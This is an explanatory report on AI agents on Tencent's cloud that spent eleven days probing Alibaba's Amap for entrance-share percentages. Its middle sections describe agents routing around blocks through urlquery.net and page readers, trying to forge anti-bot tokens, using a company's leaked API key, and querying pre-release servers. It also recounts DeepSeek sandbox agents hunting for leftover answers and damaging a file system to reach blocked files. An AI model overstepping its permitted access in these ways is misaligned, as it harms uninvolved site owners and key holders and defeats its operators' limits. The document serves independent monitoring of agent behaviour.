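# The AI agent fleet that queried Alibaba's Amap from Tencent's cloud: what researchers found in October 2026

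## The incident and the services involved

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, AI agents running on the cloud platform of the Chinese technology company Tencent repeatedly tried to read data from Amap, the map service of its rival Alibaba. They were mostly trying to find out which gate of a zoo, park or museum Amap's users go to. When Amap blocked them, the agents tried other routes, many of them through urlquery.net, a public website for checking suspicious links. A group of independent researchers, the Swarmchasers, noticed the traffic in that site's public records. They counted 1,810 scans on 4 October, the busiest day, and traced the agents to Tencent. On 16 October Tencent acknowledged that agents it used to evaluate other developers' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*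 (2026).

### Agents and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a program it writes itself. Unlike a plain chatbot, which returns a text and stops, an agent issues a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command, until it finishes or gives up. A run is one agent's attempt at one question, from start to finish.

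Developers do not want an agent's commands to execute on machines that matter, so they give each run a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what the agent's code can do. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) describes the sandbox platform that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for both training and testing. In training, the model attempts a task inside a sandbox, software scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model based on the score. Testing works in nearly the same way, but the score is used only to measure what the model can do.

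A single unit of DeepSeek's platform, about 160 server nodes, handles some 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has held around 380,000 at once. One job can request up to 32,000. A typical sandbox runs for about 15 minutes, though some last more than three hours. Staff could not follow that many runs as they happen, so the operator relies on automatic restrictions and logs.

Isolation is needed in practice. One DeepSeek agent ran an ordinary text search from the top of the file system, read a file that triggered a bug in the operating system's kernel, and crashed it. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to do anything but search. Other cases look more purposeful. Huang and colleagues describe agents that searched the platform's logs for leftover answers, scanned for reachable servers that might hold a finished solution, and fetched code from GitHub through a service meant for distributing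 software packages. After the engineers blocked access to some files, an agent tried to read them by swapping the stored data of two files, which damaged the file system. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final answer cannot reliably show whether an agent solved its task in the intended way. DeepSeek's agents had no connection to Amap, but like the agents that queried it, they tended to try another route when one was blocked.

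Whoever runs a sandbox decides how much of the internet it can reach. DeepSeek's training software sets a list of permitted services for each task, and a filter on the sandbox rejects all other traffic. This works well for programming tasks, where an engineer can list in advance the package libraries the agent will need. It is a poor fit for a browsing test, where the tester wants to see whether the agent can find the right page by itself, because a short list of permitted pages would reveal much of the answer.

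Live websites are also useful to testers because they contain figures that change with people's habits. A model cannot have memorised such a figure, so a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the agent looked it up. However, the website belongs to someone else, who may not have agreed to the test. Tencent's project seems to have been a test of this kind. In *研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图*, 岳 (2026) reported for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that a person close to Tencent had told the Swarmchasers the project mainly tested how well other developers' models browse the web and answer questions.

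### Amap and the entrance share

Amap, known in China as Gaode, is roughly China's counterpart to Google Maps. Alibaba bought its developer, AutoNavi, in 2014. Alibaba (2026) put Amap's monthly users at close to one billion in January, citing the data firm QuestMobile, and TMTPost's *Alibaba's Amap Brings Its Street-Level Business Rankings to Singapore* gives QuestMobile's figure as 996 million. More than 170 million people use Amap on an ordinary day, according to Alibaba (2025), and its database covers over 200 million places.

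Amap has enough people following its directions to work out where they go. For a large zoo or park with several gates, Amap's page shows the entrance share, which is the percentage of Amap users navigating to the place who go to a given entrance. *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) records a reading of 41% for the East Gate of World Park in Beijing and 25% for the South Gate. A visitor might use the figure to decide where a taxi should stop. No other company can produce it independently, because it describes Amap's own users.

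A person can look the number up in a browser, but a program has more trouble. *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), explains why. Amap's place pages rely on the visitor's browser to generate session cookies, small pieces of data that link requests from the same visit, and security tokens, short codes that help show a request comes from a genuine page view. A simple program that requests the page without running its scripts has neither. Traffic that looks suspicious must also pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for machines. Some requests in the October episode ended at a login screen instead.

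Sites put up such anti-bot protection because a program can request thousands of pages in the time a person takes to read one, which uses up server capacity and lets a competitor copy a database that was expensive to build. A login also lets the site identify who is making requests, so that it can set a limit or close an account. Amap shows the entrance share freely to people, so it isn't secret, but tries to withhold it from automated visitors. Much of the disagreement over how serious the agents' conduct was is about how much that difference matters.

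### The web services the agents used

The service at the centre of the episode, urlquery.net, is a security tool. Users submit links they distrust, and urlquery.net opens them in its own sandboxed browser. *About urlquery.net* lists what the service records, including network requests, script activity and a screenshot. A scan is one submission and the report it produces. The browser can send many requests to the submitted site during a single scan, so scan and request counts differ widely.

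urlquery.net gives an agent that Amap keeps blocking access to a real browser on someone else's machine. The agents left a public record of their attempts there. According to the site's *Frequently asked questions*, submissions made without an account always produce public reports, which anyone can search without signing in.

A program running in a borrowed browser also needs a way to send back what it finds, and the agents mostly used inboxes at Webhook.site for this. A webhook is a message that one web service automatically sends to another when something happens. Webhook.site gives developers who are testing webhooks a temporary web address and displays whatever anyone sends to it. Free addresses last a week and stop working after 50 requests, according to Webhook.site's *Features & Pricing*. The inboxes offer little privacy, and the Swarmchasers could open and read some of the ones the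 agents had created.

A proxy is a server that passes on another machine's web requests. An operator can place one between its sandboxes and the internet so that all outgoing traffic passes through one point, where software can filter and log it. Some proxies add their own name to the requests they forward. A proxy in this incident added the name "hysandbox-ats", which is a large part of the case for tracing the agents to Tencent.

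The other way to get data out of a service is through an application programming interface, or API, which many services run to answer programs directly, without a web page. An API key is a credential that a program sends to identify a paying or registered user, so that the service can count that user's requests and refuse them if necessary. Webhook.site, for instance, asks its account holders to include a key whenever they call its API. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) note in *We found a Chinese fleet* that Amap's keys can come with a security code, which Amap recommends that developers keep on their own servers. Some developers instead leave keys and codes in software they publish, and a stranger who finds a working pair can make requests in the developer's name.

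### The Swarmchasers and their two reports

The Swarmchasers met at a hackathon on "AI Swarm Dynamics", where strangers from several countries set out to build tools for tracking runaway agents. 钛媒体 describes their discovery of the Amap traffic as pure accident. Some members have ties to AI safety organisations. Ethan Elasky is chief executive of Palaestra Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and another member, Frank, lists the same affiliation. Jonathan Elsworth Eicher co-founded the Antimemetics Institute, also a nonprofit, according to 岳. Alecto Irene Perez and Elasky were lead authors of the group's first report, and Rowan Howard-Jones handled its correspondence. Two authors, Frank and ConcurrentSquared, publish under single names or pseudonyms.

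The group published two reports. The preliminary one, *We found a Chinese agent fleet*, is dated 4 October and came out at the hackathon while the agents were still running. Its evidence originally ended at 00:45 UTC on 5 October, but the group later added updates that follow the activity into 6 October. The full report, *We found a Chinese fleet*, appeared on 14 October, after the activity had ended, and covers the whole period from 28 September to 8 October. It includes material that was not yet available for the first report, such as an exchange of messages with some of the agents. It is also more careful in places. The preliminary report calls the agents "likely from Tencent Hy", short for Hunyuan, which is both Tencent's family of AI models and the unit that develops them. The full report describes a sandbox consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure, which leaves open whose model was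 running inside it.

Both reports call the agents a "fleet" rather than the more familiar "swarm". The group uses "agent fleet" to mean many agents working in parallel on the same kind of task with no sign that they communicate, whereas agents in a swarm explicitly coordinate with one another. Agents that share a model, similar instructions and the same obstacle may well arrive at the same workaround separately, so dozens of runs turning to the same scanning website within a few days need not mean that the agents planned it together. The researchers could search only the places they could see, so Eicher and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of coordination in real time.

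The visible part of the fleet was also small by the industry's standards. On 4 October, Perez and colleagues generally saw between four and eight runs active at once, with a peak of 14. DeepSeek's platform, by comparison, can hold hundreds of thousands of sandboxes.

The Swarmchasers also use the loaded word "rogue". According to The Straits Times, the group told readers that it applies the word to agents that act outside their intended scope or complete a task in unintended ways. The word does not imply that the agents had escaped from Tencent or turned against it, and it can apply to an agent working on exactly the question it received.

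Press coverage began with the preliminary report. TechCrunch ran a story on 5 October, and the technology forum Slashdot passed it on the next day in *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026), noting that the researchers resisted the term "swarm". On 7 October, a week before the full report, Downing (2026) put the figure of 1,810 scans in a headline on the hardware news site Tom's Hardware, in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data from rival*. "Pulled data" is accurate for only a handful of runs. A scan is an attempt, and most of the attempts the Swarmchasers recorded failed outright or returned an anti-bot page, a login screen or a blank result.

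## How the researchers found the activity and what they counted

### Earlier agent traffic on urlquery.net

Researchers had a reason to watch urlquery.net before they found the Amap queries there. On 23 September 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026), a study of the site's public records. It describes about 30,000 scans, dated from November 2025 to 16 September 2026, that may have come from AI agents.

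In one example from 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly. When that failed, it tried a service that converts web pages into text. Finally, it put its own program into a web address and submitted the address to urlquery.net, a site for checking suspicious links, whose browser ran the program. The same method appears in thousands of scans from mid-April onward. Much of the traffic seems to have come from agents answering ordinary web search questions, but in three cases in May and June, the agents went on to try to hack the site that held the data. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any of those attempts worked.

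They also released their dataset and asked others to keep looking. This mattered for the Amap case because anyone interested could then see which public archive to search and roughly what to search for. According to the TechCrunch story relayed by Slashdot, much agent activity has been easy to find this way because agents tend to reuse the same techniques and make little effort to hide.

A group called the Swarmchasers was tracing AI agent activity before the October hackathon, though the people who investigated Amap may have first come together there. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), published on 10 September, describes a Discord server of that name whose members said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. One member, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had given his own AI agent published data on an earlier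 incident and told it to look elsewhere for the same signs, such as the odd names agents gave themselves and phrases they reused.

### The hackathon

The AI Swarm Dynamics hackathon began on 3 October. According to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026), AI Digest and Grove Research organised it, and the participants meant to build tools for analysing the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. One member of the team had already written software that collected and sorted urlquery.net's public reports.

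That evening the team used it for a frequency count, which ranks websites by how many scans they receive. Amap came first for 4 October. People normally submit links they distrust to urlquery.net, so there was no obvious reason for one of China's best-known map services to top the list. A frequency count is crude, but unlike a search for known fingerprints, it can turn up agents that behave differently from earlier ones. The count alone does not show whether scans came from an agent, a script or a crowd of people, so someone still had to open the reports and read the submitted programs.

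The count was made on the evening of 3 October, but the result is for 4 October, probably because of time zones. The site's records use UTC and contain only four Amap scans for 3 October, so the count must have included some hours of 4 October. An evening in North America would fit.

The team moved on from the scans to the inboxes where some programs sent their results, and from there to Tencent's cloud. According to 钛媒体, the team submitted its preliminary report to the hackathon the next day. The researchers therefore had about a day to get from an odd ranking to a published claim about a large company, and the agents were still working while the report was being written. This is one reason several different totals have been reported.

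### The daily record

Perez and colleagues found a single scan of an Amap place page on 25 August and no others until 28 September. At 18:37 UTC that day, the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, began to capture Amap pages for the places the agents first worked on. The first 20 scans on urlquery.net followed at 20:57, all for the Summer Palace in Beijing. The gap of more than two hours suggests that the agents tried archived copies before they turned to the scanner.

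The scans for the following days, by UTC date, were:

| Date | Scans | Places | Scans per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 29 September | 3 | not given | – |
| 30 September | 144 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 October | 67 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 2 October | 0 | 0 | – |
| 3 October | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 October | 1,810 | 213 | 8.5 |
| Total | 2,048 | 216 | 9.5 |

The daily figures add up to 2,048, the total that FintecDaily gives. FintecDaily also gives a figure of 216 different places. About 88% of the scans fall on 4 October, after a few small batches and a lull. This pattern would fit an operator who tested a set-up on a handful of questions before launching the rest, but the scan records contain nothing about the operator's plans.

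The bottom row counts fewer places than the sum of the rows above it because the agents returned to some places on more than one day. Of the 216 places, 213 came up on 4 October and the other three only on earlier days. At least six of the nine places from 30 September must therefore have come up again on 4 October. Either the agents had not finished with them or someone had set the same questions again.

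On the busiest day, the fleet scanned each place an average of 8.5 times, which shows that it usually returned to a place repeatedly. A program that was only collecting pages could have moved on after one visit. The average is not the number of tries an agent typically needed to get an answer, since most places never yielded one. Several runs may also have worked on the same question, so the scans of a place did not necessarily all come from one agent.

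### Why other totals circulate

Press accounts and the two reports give at least four other figures for the same episode. The figures measure different things, and their counting periods do not all end on the same day.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Scans in the daily record | 28 September to 4 October | FintecDaily |
| 2,599 | Submissions involving any Amap domain | Up to 5 October | 岳 |
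| More than 2,600 | Attempts to extract data | 28 September to 8 October | Eicher and colleagues |
| 2,818 | Attempts | Reported on 16 October for the whole episode | The Straits Times |
| At least 35,300 | Network requests to Amap | Up to 5 October | 岳 |

The difference between 2,048 and 2,599 comes partly from the extra day and partly from a wider definition. Perez and colleagues also published a breakdown by six-hour period. It covers every web address under Amap's two domains, amap.com and gaode.com, and sorts the submissions into "direct", "relay", "carrier" and "other". A direct submission presumably gave urlquery.net an Amap address to open. Judging by the labels, a relay seems to be another website that fetches Amap's page for the agent, and a carrier seems to be a page elsewhere that contains the agent's program.

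The breakdown's counts of direct submissions for 28, 29 and 30 September (20, 3 and 144) match the daily record. For 30 September, the breakdown also includes six carriers, which bring its total to 150. For 1 October, it has 90 submissions by 18:00 UTC, while the daily record has 67 for the whole day. So the figure of 2,048 apparently leaves out submissions by indirect routes, while 2,599 includes them. The published numbers don't show how much of the difference of 551 comes from 5 October and how much from relays and carriers on earlier days.

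Eicher and colleagues report "more than 2,600 attempts" over the full 11 days. Two days after they published, Reuters reported 2,818, which is compatible with their figure, but did not explain what counts as an attempt. The extra 200 or so could reflect a later update or a broader definition. If 2,818 extends the same count as 2,599, the agents made only about 219 submissions after 5 October, and the activity was nearly over by the time most people read about it.

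The largest figure, 35,300, is the number of requests that urlquery.net's browser sent to Amap during the scans. Even an ordinary web page causes many requests, because the browser fetches scripts, images, fonts and data separately from the page itself. An agent's own program can add more, for instance by trying several Amap addresses in turn.

The 35,300 requests came from 2,599 submissions, an average of about 13.6 each, but the ratio changed over time. The first 20 scans of the Summer Palace produced 1,833 requests, or about 92 each. On 30 September the figure was about 14, and between 12:00 and 18:00 UTC on 1 October it was below five. One plausible reason is that the agents began by loading Amap's complete map page and later wrote programs that requested one particular piece of data. The number of requests is some indication of the load on Amap's servers, but it is a poor measure of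 how often an agent tried to get an answer.

Amap seems to have returned a success code for 172 of the 239 submissions (72%) in the periods up to noon UTC on 1 October. The published column that gives the 172 isn't defined, but its numbers never exceed the number of submissions. Some of these responses may not have contained an answer, because a server can send a success code with a CAPTCHA or an empty page. Even where a result came back, the researchers could not determine whether an agent read it, according to The Straits Times.

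Some headlines overstated the findings. The headline of *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, puts the word for "jailbreak" next to the figure of 2,600, but the article reports that the researchers found no evidence of agents breaking out of Tencent's sandbox or entering Amap's internal systems.

### What the public records leave out

All of these totals are minimums because urlquery.net does not keep every report indefinitely. FintecDaily describes 2,048 as a lower limit because some records had expired. If the oldest reports disappear first, the early days would be undercounted most, and the jump on 4 October would look a little steeper than it was. But missing reports could hardly explain a rise from four scans to 1,810.

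The researchers could also have missed private scans and activity that didn't go through urlquery.net. Cable and colleagues could not rule out that the agents they studied had succeeded in one of these ways, and the same applies here. For example, an agent that fetched a cached copy of an Amap page directly from its sandbox would leave no trace on urlquery.net. The Wayback Machine captures of 28 September show that agents were using other routes from the first evening.

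The researchers also had to decide which scans belonged to the fleet. This was fairly easy up to 4 October. There had been only one Amap place scan in the preceding month, so ordinary users cannot have contributed much to the total of 2,048. Attribution became harder after the preliminary report came out, because readers could open the same pages and copy the same programs. By 5 October at least one outsider was posting messages into an inbox the agents used. Perez and colleagues attribute a 6 October scan of the Shanghai Museum to the fleet only by inference, because it carried no tag and used no known inbox.

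The records don't contain the agents' instructions or reasoning, so the Swarmchasers had to infer the questions from the programs.

### Why agents and not an ordinary scraper

A scraper is a program that automatically collects data from web pages, usually by applying one fixed method to a long list of addresses. Companies often scrape one another's sites, so scraping was the obvious alternative explanation for a burst of traffic from Tencent's cloud to Amap.

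The small number of places scanned makes it less likely that a competitor was copying Amap's data. Amap lists over 200 million places, and the scans covered 216 of them in the week to 4 October, or about one in a million. A competitor would have little use for the entrances of 216 parks, museums and hospitals, and little reason to send its requests through a public website that records them for anyone to read.

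The way the scans changed is stronger evidence of an agent. 岳 reports that the researchers saw repeated queries about the same place within a short time, with the method of access changing from one query to the next, and considered this typical of an agent. A scraper that reaches a login screen usually records an error or repeats the request until its programmer rewrites it, but here new code kept appearing during the work. According to 观察者网, the Swarmchasers analysed 426 programs, a large number for about 200 lookups. The routes also changed, with carriers rising from 4% of submissions on 30 September to a third in the first 18 hours of 1 October.

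A stubborn engineer could do the same for a single place, and according to DoNews' *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, the workarounds are the sort an engineer would think of. It is much harder to see how people could have worked as fast as the runs did on 4 October. Perez and colleagues count four to eight runs active at once for much of that day, with a peak of 14, and in the busiest hour the runs dealt with 51 places.

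Those numbers also give a rough estimate of how long the agents spent on each place. The average number of jobs in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each job takes. If no more than 14 runs were active during the hour with 51 places, and each run handled one place, the average visible time per place was at most about 16 minutes (14 ÷ 51 of an hour). With four to eight active runs, it would be roughly five to nine minutes. These estimates cover only the part of a run that left traces on urlquery.net, so the full runs may have been longer. Still, the estimates are in the same range as the quarter of an hour a typical sandbox lasts on DeepSeek's platform, and the pace would be very fast for people writing and debugging code by hand.

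The attempts fell into separate series, each devoted to one question about one place. They look more like a test in which every question gets its own run than like the work of an engineer using AI to write a scraper. The scans alone make the second explanation hard to rule out, because an AI coding assistant can quickly produce variations of a program and a person could start several at once. But later evidence supports the first. Some of the agents answered messages from the researchers, and on 16 October Tencent described the visitors as agents it had used to evaluate models.

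### Looking for coordination

The Swarmchasers could call the agents a swarm, by their own definition, only if they found some sign that one agent had passed information to another.

The researchers knew how agents might communicate from the incident behind the Axios story, in which thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki as a message board to trade answers to a timed test. The agents that queried Amap had tools they could have used in the same way. One agent could have put a result into a web inbox for another to collect, or left a message on a page they both knew about.

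Perez and colleagues searched urlquery.net for agents reading an inbox back and for a message channel shared by several runs, and found neither. They also looked for synchronised changes, since agents that exchange tips might all switch to a new method at once, and found none.

The researchers did find copying. Some programs written for one place reappeared in scans for another, with only small differences. In every case they found, the original was already in urlquery.net's public records when the copy appeared, so an agent could have found the earlier report and reused the code. The first agent could have influenced the second this way without intending to or knowing that it existed. If a copy had appeared before the original was public, the agents must have had some private connection, or someone must have given them the same code.

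An example from 5 October shows how such copying can resemble teamwork. The first new program that day was a near-copy of one that had obtained an answer on the 4th. Later that day, programs about Beijing Wildlife Park began sending their results to an inbox the fleet had used before. A copied program keeps the inbox address written into it unless someone changes it, so the shared inbox could be left over from copying rather than a sign that the runs were working together.

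Eicher and colleagues reached the same conclusion after the activity had ended. They add that the agents seem to share inputs, and they attribute the similar behaviour to shared goals and, presumably, shared architectures.

The result is only partly reassuring because the researchers could not see the traffic inside Tencent's network. Agents that exchanged files within the sandbox platform would have looked just as independent from outside. Tencent, which could check its own logs, also reported no evidence of coordination, but nobody outside the company has been able to repeat that check.

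### The pause on 5 October and the end of the activity

At 03:33 UTC on 5 October, someone outside the group posted a note to one agent's inbox. It cited the preliminary report and told the operator to "rotate its infrastructure", meaning switch to new servers and addresses. The last tagged Amap scan of the morning came 38 minutes later, at 04:11, and the fleet then went quiet for nearly eight hours.

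The fleet's later activity makes it less likely that the operator had shut it down after reading the warning note or the report. Scans with the fleet's markers resumed at 12:00 UTC, mostly for places that the agents had worked on before without finishing. Only four places were new. At 13:51 the programs began sending results again to the inbox that contained the note. They continued until it reached Webhook.site's limit of 50 requests, and a new inbox appeared at 15:47. Four more followed early on 6 October. Perez and colleagues conclude that the new inboxes were a response to the limit and not to the note. An operator who wanted to avoid attention would be unlikely to reuse an inbox that strangers were known to be reading.

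The cause of the pause is unknown. It lasted from just after noon until eight in the evening, China time, which could mean that a batch had finished and someone started the next one hours later. It could equally have been a technical fault. An operator may also have stopped the agents because of the report and then restarted them without changing anything, though that would have been an odd reaction.

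The agents did somewhat better after the break. On 4 October, two runs had read out entrance shares. Between 13:51 UTC on the 5th and 02:00 on the 6th, Perez and colleagues recorded three more successes: Beijing Wildlife Park, where 26% of users went to the main gate, then World Park, and finally the Shanghai Museum, subject to the reservation about attribution above. The World Park reading came about three minutes after the new inbox was set up. The runs also tried new services, including other websites for hosting pages and sending notifications. Some of the improvement may have come from reusing earlier work, since the restart began with a near-copy of a program that had already worked.

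The fleet was still active at 03:02 UTC on 6 October, when the preliminary report's updates end. An exchange published by Eicher and colleagues shows an agent confirming a result at 23:57 UTC on 7 October, just before the last day of recorded activity. No public daily count covers this final stretch in as much detail as the first week, but the totals suggest it was much quieter than 4 October.

The traces stop after 8 October. FintecDaily assumes that the operator had finished the test and shut the agents down. According to 观察者网, a person close to Tencent also told the Swarmchasers that the project was over. The accounts do not establish whether it ended as planned or Tencent stopped it early because of the publicity.

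## What the agents were asked and how they tried to get the answer

### The question

The Swarmchasers inferred the agents' questions from their programs. 岳 gives a typical example: which entrance do most Amap users choose when navigating to a certain zoo, and what percentage choose it? The agents worked on the same question for parks, museums and hospitals. *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* (字母AI, 2026), an article on TMTPost's website, lists Chengdu's panda base, Chaoyang Park in Beijing, Tongren Hospital, the Guangdong Museum and the Wuhan Botanical Garden among the places.

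According to 观察者网, agents also tried to count the entrances and exits of a scenic area. 字母AI mentions an inbox with traces of a task from 30 September about a cancer statistics website. The entrance questions may therefore have been part of a larger test.

钛媒体 explains that the entrance share is close to ideal for a tester. Each question has one answer, which Amap's page shows as an exact percentage, so answers are easy to mark. A model cannot recall the figure or easily find it with a search engine. Asking for the percentage also guards against lucky guesses. An agent that knew nothing about a zoo with three gates could pick the busiest one a third of the time, but it would rarely guess the right percentage too.

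The agents' questions also covered the kinds of things people ask AI assistants. Alibaba connected its Qwen app to its own everyday services in January, and Tencent began trials of an assistant in WeChat in June. Both companies need models that can look up practical details about real places. The Swarmchasers suspect the queries are linked to Hy-LifeSearch, an internal Tencent search benchmark.

One drawback, which seems small, is that the percentage changes with people's habits, so an answer key goes out of date unless the marker allows some margin. Some of the agents' programs accepted stored copies of a page up to 30 days old, 钛媒体 reports, so a reasonably recent number was enough.

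Amap, the only source, blocks automated visitors, which is a bigger problem. A person with a browser could answer the question in a minute. An agent that stopped when Amap blocked it would have to report that it could not find the answer. If only the right percentage earned credit, that report would score no better than an invented number. Tencent has not published its marking scheme or said whether the instructions told agents to stop when a website blocked them, so it is hard to say how far the agents departed from their task and how much the task's design led them to try a workaround.

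### From question to answer at Chengdu Zoo

Chengdu Zoo is the clearest example of a run that retrieved the figures. The agent could not open the page in the usual way. 字母AI explains that the agents used tools made for AI agents instead of an ordinary browser, so their requests lacked the cookies and tokens that Amap expects. FintecDaily adds that the sandbox's network restrictions kept the agents from reaching Amap directly. Either obstacle would have been enough to make an agent try another method.

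The run then used Jina, an outside service that opens web pages and returns their content as plain text. Developers of AI programs often use such services because a model can read the text without processing the page's layout and scripts. Jina returned the text of a stored copy of the zoo's Amap page through urlquery.net, where the researchers later found it.

The answer to the question was the north gate. The returned text gave 71% for that gate, 23% for the east gate and 6% for the southeast gate. These figures add up to 100%, so the list appears to be complete.

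The percentages cover only people who navigated to the zoo with Amap, so they exclude anyone who came by metro without using the app. The Straits Times describes them slightly more broadly, as data on visitor arrivals.

The result came back on 4 October, but there is some reason to doubt that an agent used it. On 7 October, agents began writing to an address the researchers had set up, and they asked about Chengdu Zoo, among other places. Another run may have been working on the same question, or the earlier result may never have reached an agent that could use it.

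### Borrowed browsers and page readers

钛媒体 sorts the agents' workarounds into five kinds, ranked by how far the agents overstepped, not by when they used each one. Nothing published indicates that each agent began with the mildest method and moved on to more serious ones.

The mildest method was to use urlquery.net's browser. Nearly all the recorded attempts involved this in some form, because the counts come from urlquery.net's records.

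This rarely produced an answer. A page like Amap's usually loads its layout first and its data separately, so a browser can display the layout even if the site withholds the data. A borrowed browser can run scripts, but it is still an automated visitor without an Amap account, so Amap could show it a CAPTCHA or a login screen.

The service urlquery.net opens links for anyone who submits them, so the agents did not have to break into anything to use it. But they used it for a purpose its operators had not intended, at the operators' expense. Amap received the requests from urlquery.net's machines, so it could not have traced them directly to Tencent from its own logs. The agents may or may not have wanted this effect.

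The agents also used services that fetch pages on a user's behalf. Besides Jina, 钛媒体 names Microlink, which provides a remote browser, and Baidu's translation service, which can translate a whole web page. When an agent asked Baidu to translate an Amap page, Amap received the request from Baidu's servers. Nobody reports separate counts for Microlink or Baidu, or the share of entrances retrieved through either.

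All five known answers came through Jina, but the agents rarely used it. 字母AI counts 14 Jina calls on 4 October, for seven of the 213 places the fleet worked on that day. The same article mentions the five successes alongside those calls, but Perez and colleagues date only two of the successes to 4 October. Jina therefore worked for about two of the seven places that day, and the agents seem not to have tried it for the other 206. Agents that were exchanging tips would have had good reason to share this one, so the low number of calls fits the researchers' finding that the agents worked separately.

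### Attempts on the anti-bot tokens

Other programs tackled Amap's protection directly by trying to get a valid security token. An agent with such a token could have requested the entrance data from Amap as if it were a person's browser.

Of the 426 programs the Swarmchasers decoded, about 190 (45%) mention the software library Alibaba uses against automated visitors, and 182 (43%) mention the security tokens. According to 钛媒体, some programs tried to capture tokens Amap's page had generated. Others tried to make Alibaba's software generate a token, or to replace the part of the software that does so. Amap rejected the tokens the agents produced themselves, and the researchers found no evidence that any of these attempts worked.

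Adding the two counts together would probably count many programs twice, because the library generates the tokens. A mention also doesn't prove that a program tried to get past Amap's protection. For example, a program could refer to the library only to check whether Amap's page had finished loading. The 426 programs don't represent all the scans, many of which only gave urlquery.net an ordinary Amap address to open, so the counts don't show that nearly half of the fleet's activity was an attack on Amap's protection.

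Still, tokens appear in the code too often to have come from just one or two unusual runs. These attempts are also harder to excuse than the use of an outside page reader, which an agent might need simply because its own tools cannot display a page. A program that replaces the token-generating function has no such innocent use, because it is meant to make an automated request look like something else.

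### Other people's API keys

Amap's API accepts a valid key in place of the website's tokens and CAPTCHAs, so an agent with someone else's key could bypass the website's protection.

Seven scan reports, about 0.3% of the recorded attempts, contain Amap API credentials. The best documented of these are three requests about Lizhi Park, each with a different set of credentials. The first used a key that Amap uses openly in its own web pages, but the key's quota had run out. Amap rejected the second set, which came from a tutorial published in 2022. The third set, a key and security code that a company had left in public code, worked.

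Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Tencent начали искать входы в зоопарки, а закончили чужими API-ключами*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, writes that the other keys failed because some had used up their quota and others worked only on websites their owners had approved. Owners can set such limits in advance, and here the limits kept the keys from working after strangers had found them. The company whose credentials worked apparently had no restriction that stopped an unknown program from using them.

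Using a company's leaked credentials, which worked, the agent retrieved real data: details of the place, photographs and the positions of its entrances. No published account lists the entrance share among the results, so the agent seems not to have got the answer to its question.

The requests probably cost the company very little, since the records contain only a few. 钛媒体 notes that the researchers could not find out whose account was charged for them. It matters more that the agent used a key the company had published by mistake, which did not give strangers permission to use it. urlquery.net and Jina, by contrast, let anyone submit an address.

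Antipov points out that it is unknown whether the test allowed the agents to use keys they found online. The answer would help show whether the agent disobeyed its instructions or the instructions were too loose. It would matter little to the company, because Tencent's testers could not give permission on the company's behalf.

The seven reports vary in seriousness. Amap's own web pages expose one of the keys to every visitor, and a tutorial writer may have published another as an example. Only one set of credentials clearly belonged to a company that had leaked it.

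### Development and pre-release servers

Developers usually test a new version of their company's software on separate servers before releasing it. These servers often run nearly the same software as the public service but with weaker checks, because the company expects only its own staff to use them. An agent that could not get data from Amap's public site might try to get it from a test server instead.

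The Swarmchasers found 57 scan reports for Alibaba's development or pre-release servers, covering 30 places and four machines. One machine's address led to Alibaba's internal network, which a browser on the public internet could not normally reach.

According to 观察者网, some of these servers' addresses are in public sources, so the agents may have found them without breaking into anything. But Eicher and colleagues say the systems were not intended for public use, and the agents had no apparent reason to think Alibaba would welcome their requests.

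钛媒体 reports that none of the records shows a reply from the four machines. 观察者网 writes, a little more cautiously, that the researchers could not determine whether the servers had returned a valid response. urlquery.net records the network traffic of each scan, so a useful reply would probably have left some trace, and the attempts most likely failed.

The 57 reports of agents trying pre-release servers make up only about 2% of the recorded attempts, but they cover about one in seven of the 216 places in the daily record. Each run worked on one place, so at least 30 separate runs must have tried this approach, which makes it hard to dismiss as a single agent's odd behaviour. It was also far more common than the use of API keys.

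钛媒体 ranks these attempts as the most serious of the five kinds. That is reasonable if they are judged by their targets, since a company's unreleased systems are further from public view than its website. But using the leaked API key had a worse outcome, because it returned data that a company with no part in the test may have paid for.

A person familiar with the matter told 岳 that the agents had behaved normally and had only looked for every possible way to complete the task, without trying to attack or hack anything. The published findings partly support this. No account describes an agent exploiting a software flaw in Amap's servers, and Elasky, one of the researchers, said the agents did not appear to have broken into other systems. But the person did not mention that the agents had tried to forge tokens, used borrowed credentials and sent requests to pre-release servers, which few website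 owners would regard as normal use. Tencent later called the browsing unintended.

### How often the agents succeeded

Most attempts failed, and 字母AI gives the best breakdown of how. It covers 2,372 sampled scan reports up to 17:42 UTC on 4 October, the busiest day:

| Where the scan ended | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Amap's page frame, with no data or with a login screen | 45% |
| Blank page | 24% |
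| Page written by the agent | 13% |
| CAPTCHA | 5% |
| Other or not specified | 13% |

The sample is larger than the 2,048 scans in the daily record even though it ends about six hours earlier, so it must use a broader definition, probably one that includes indirect submissions.

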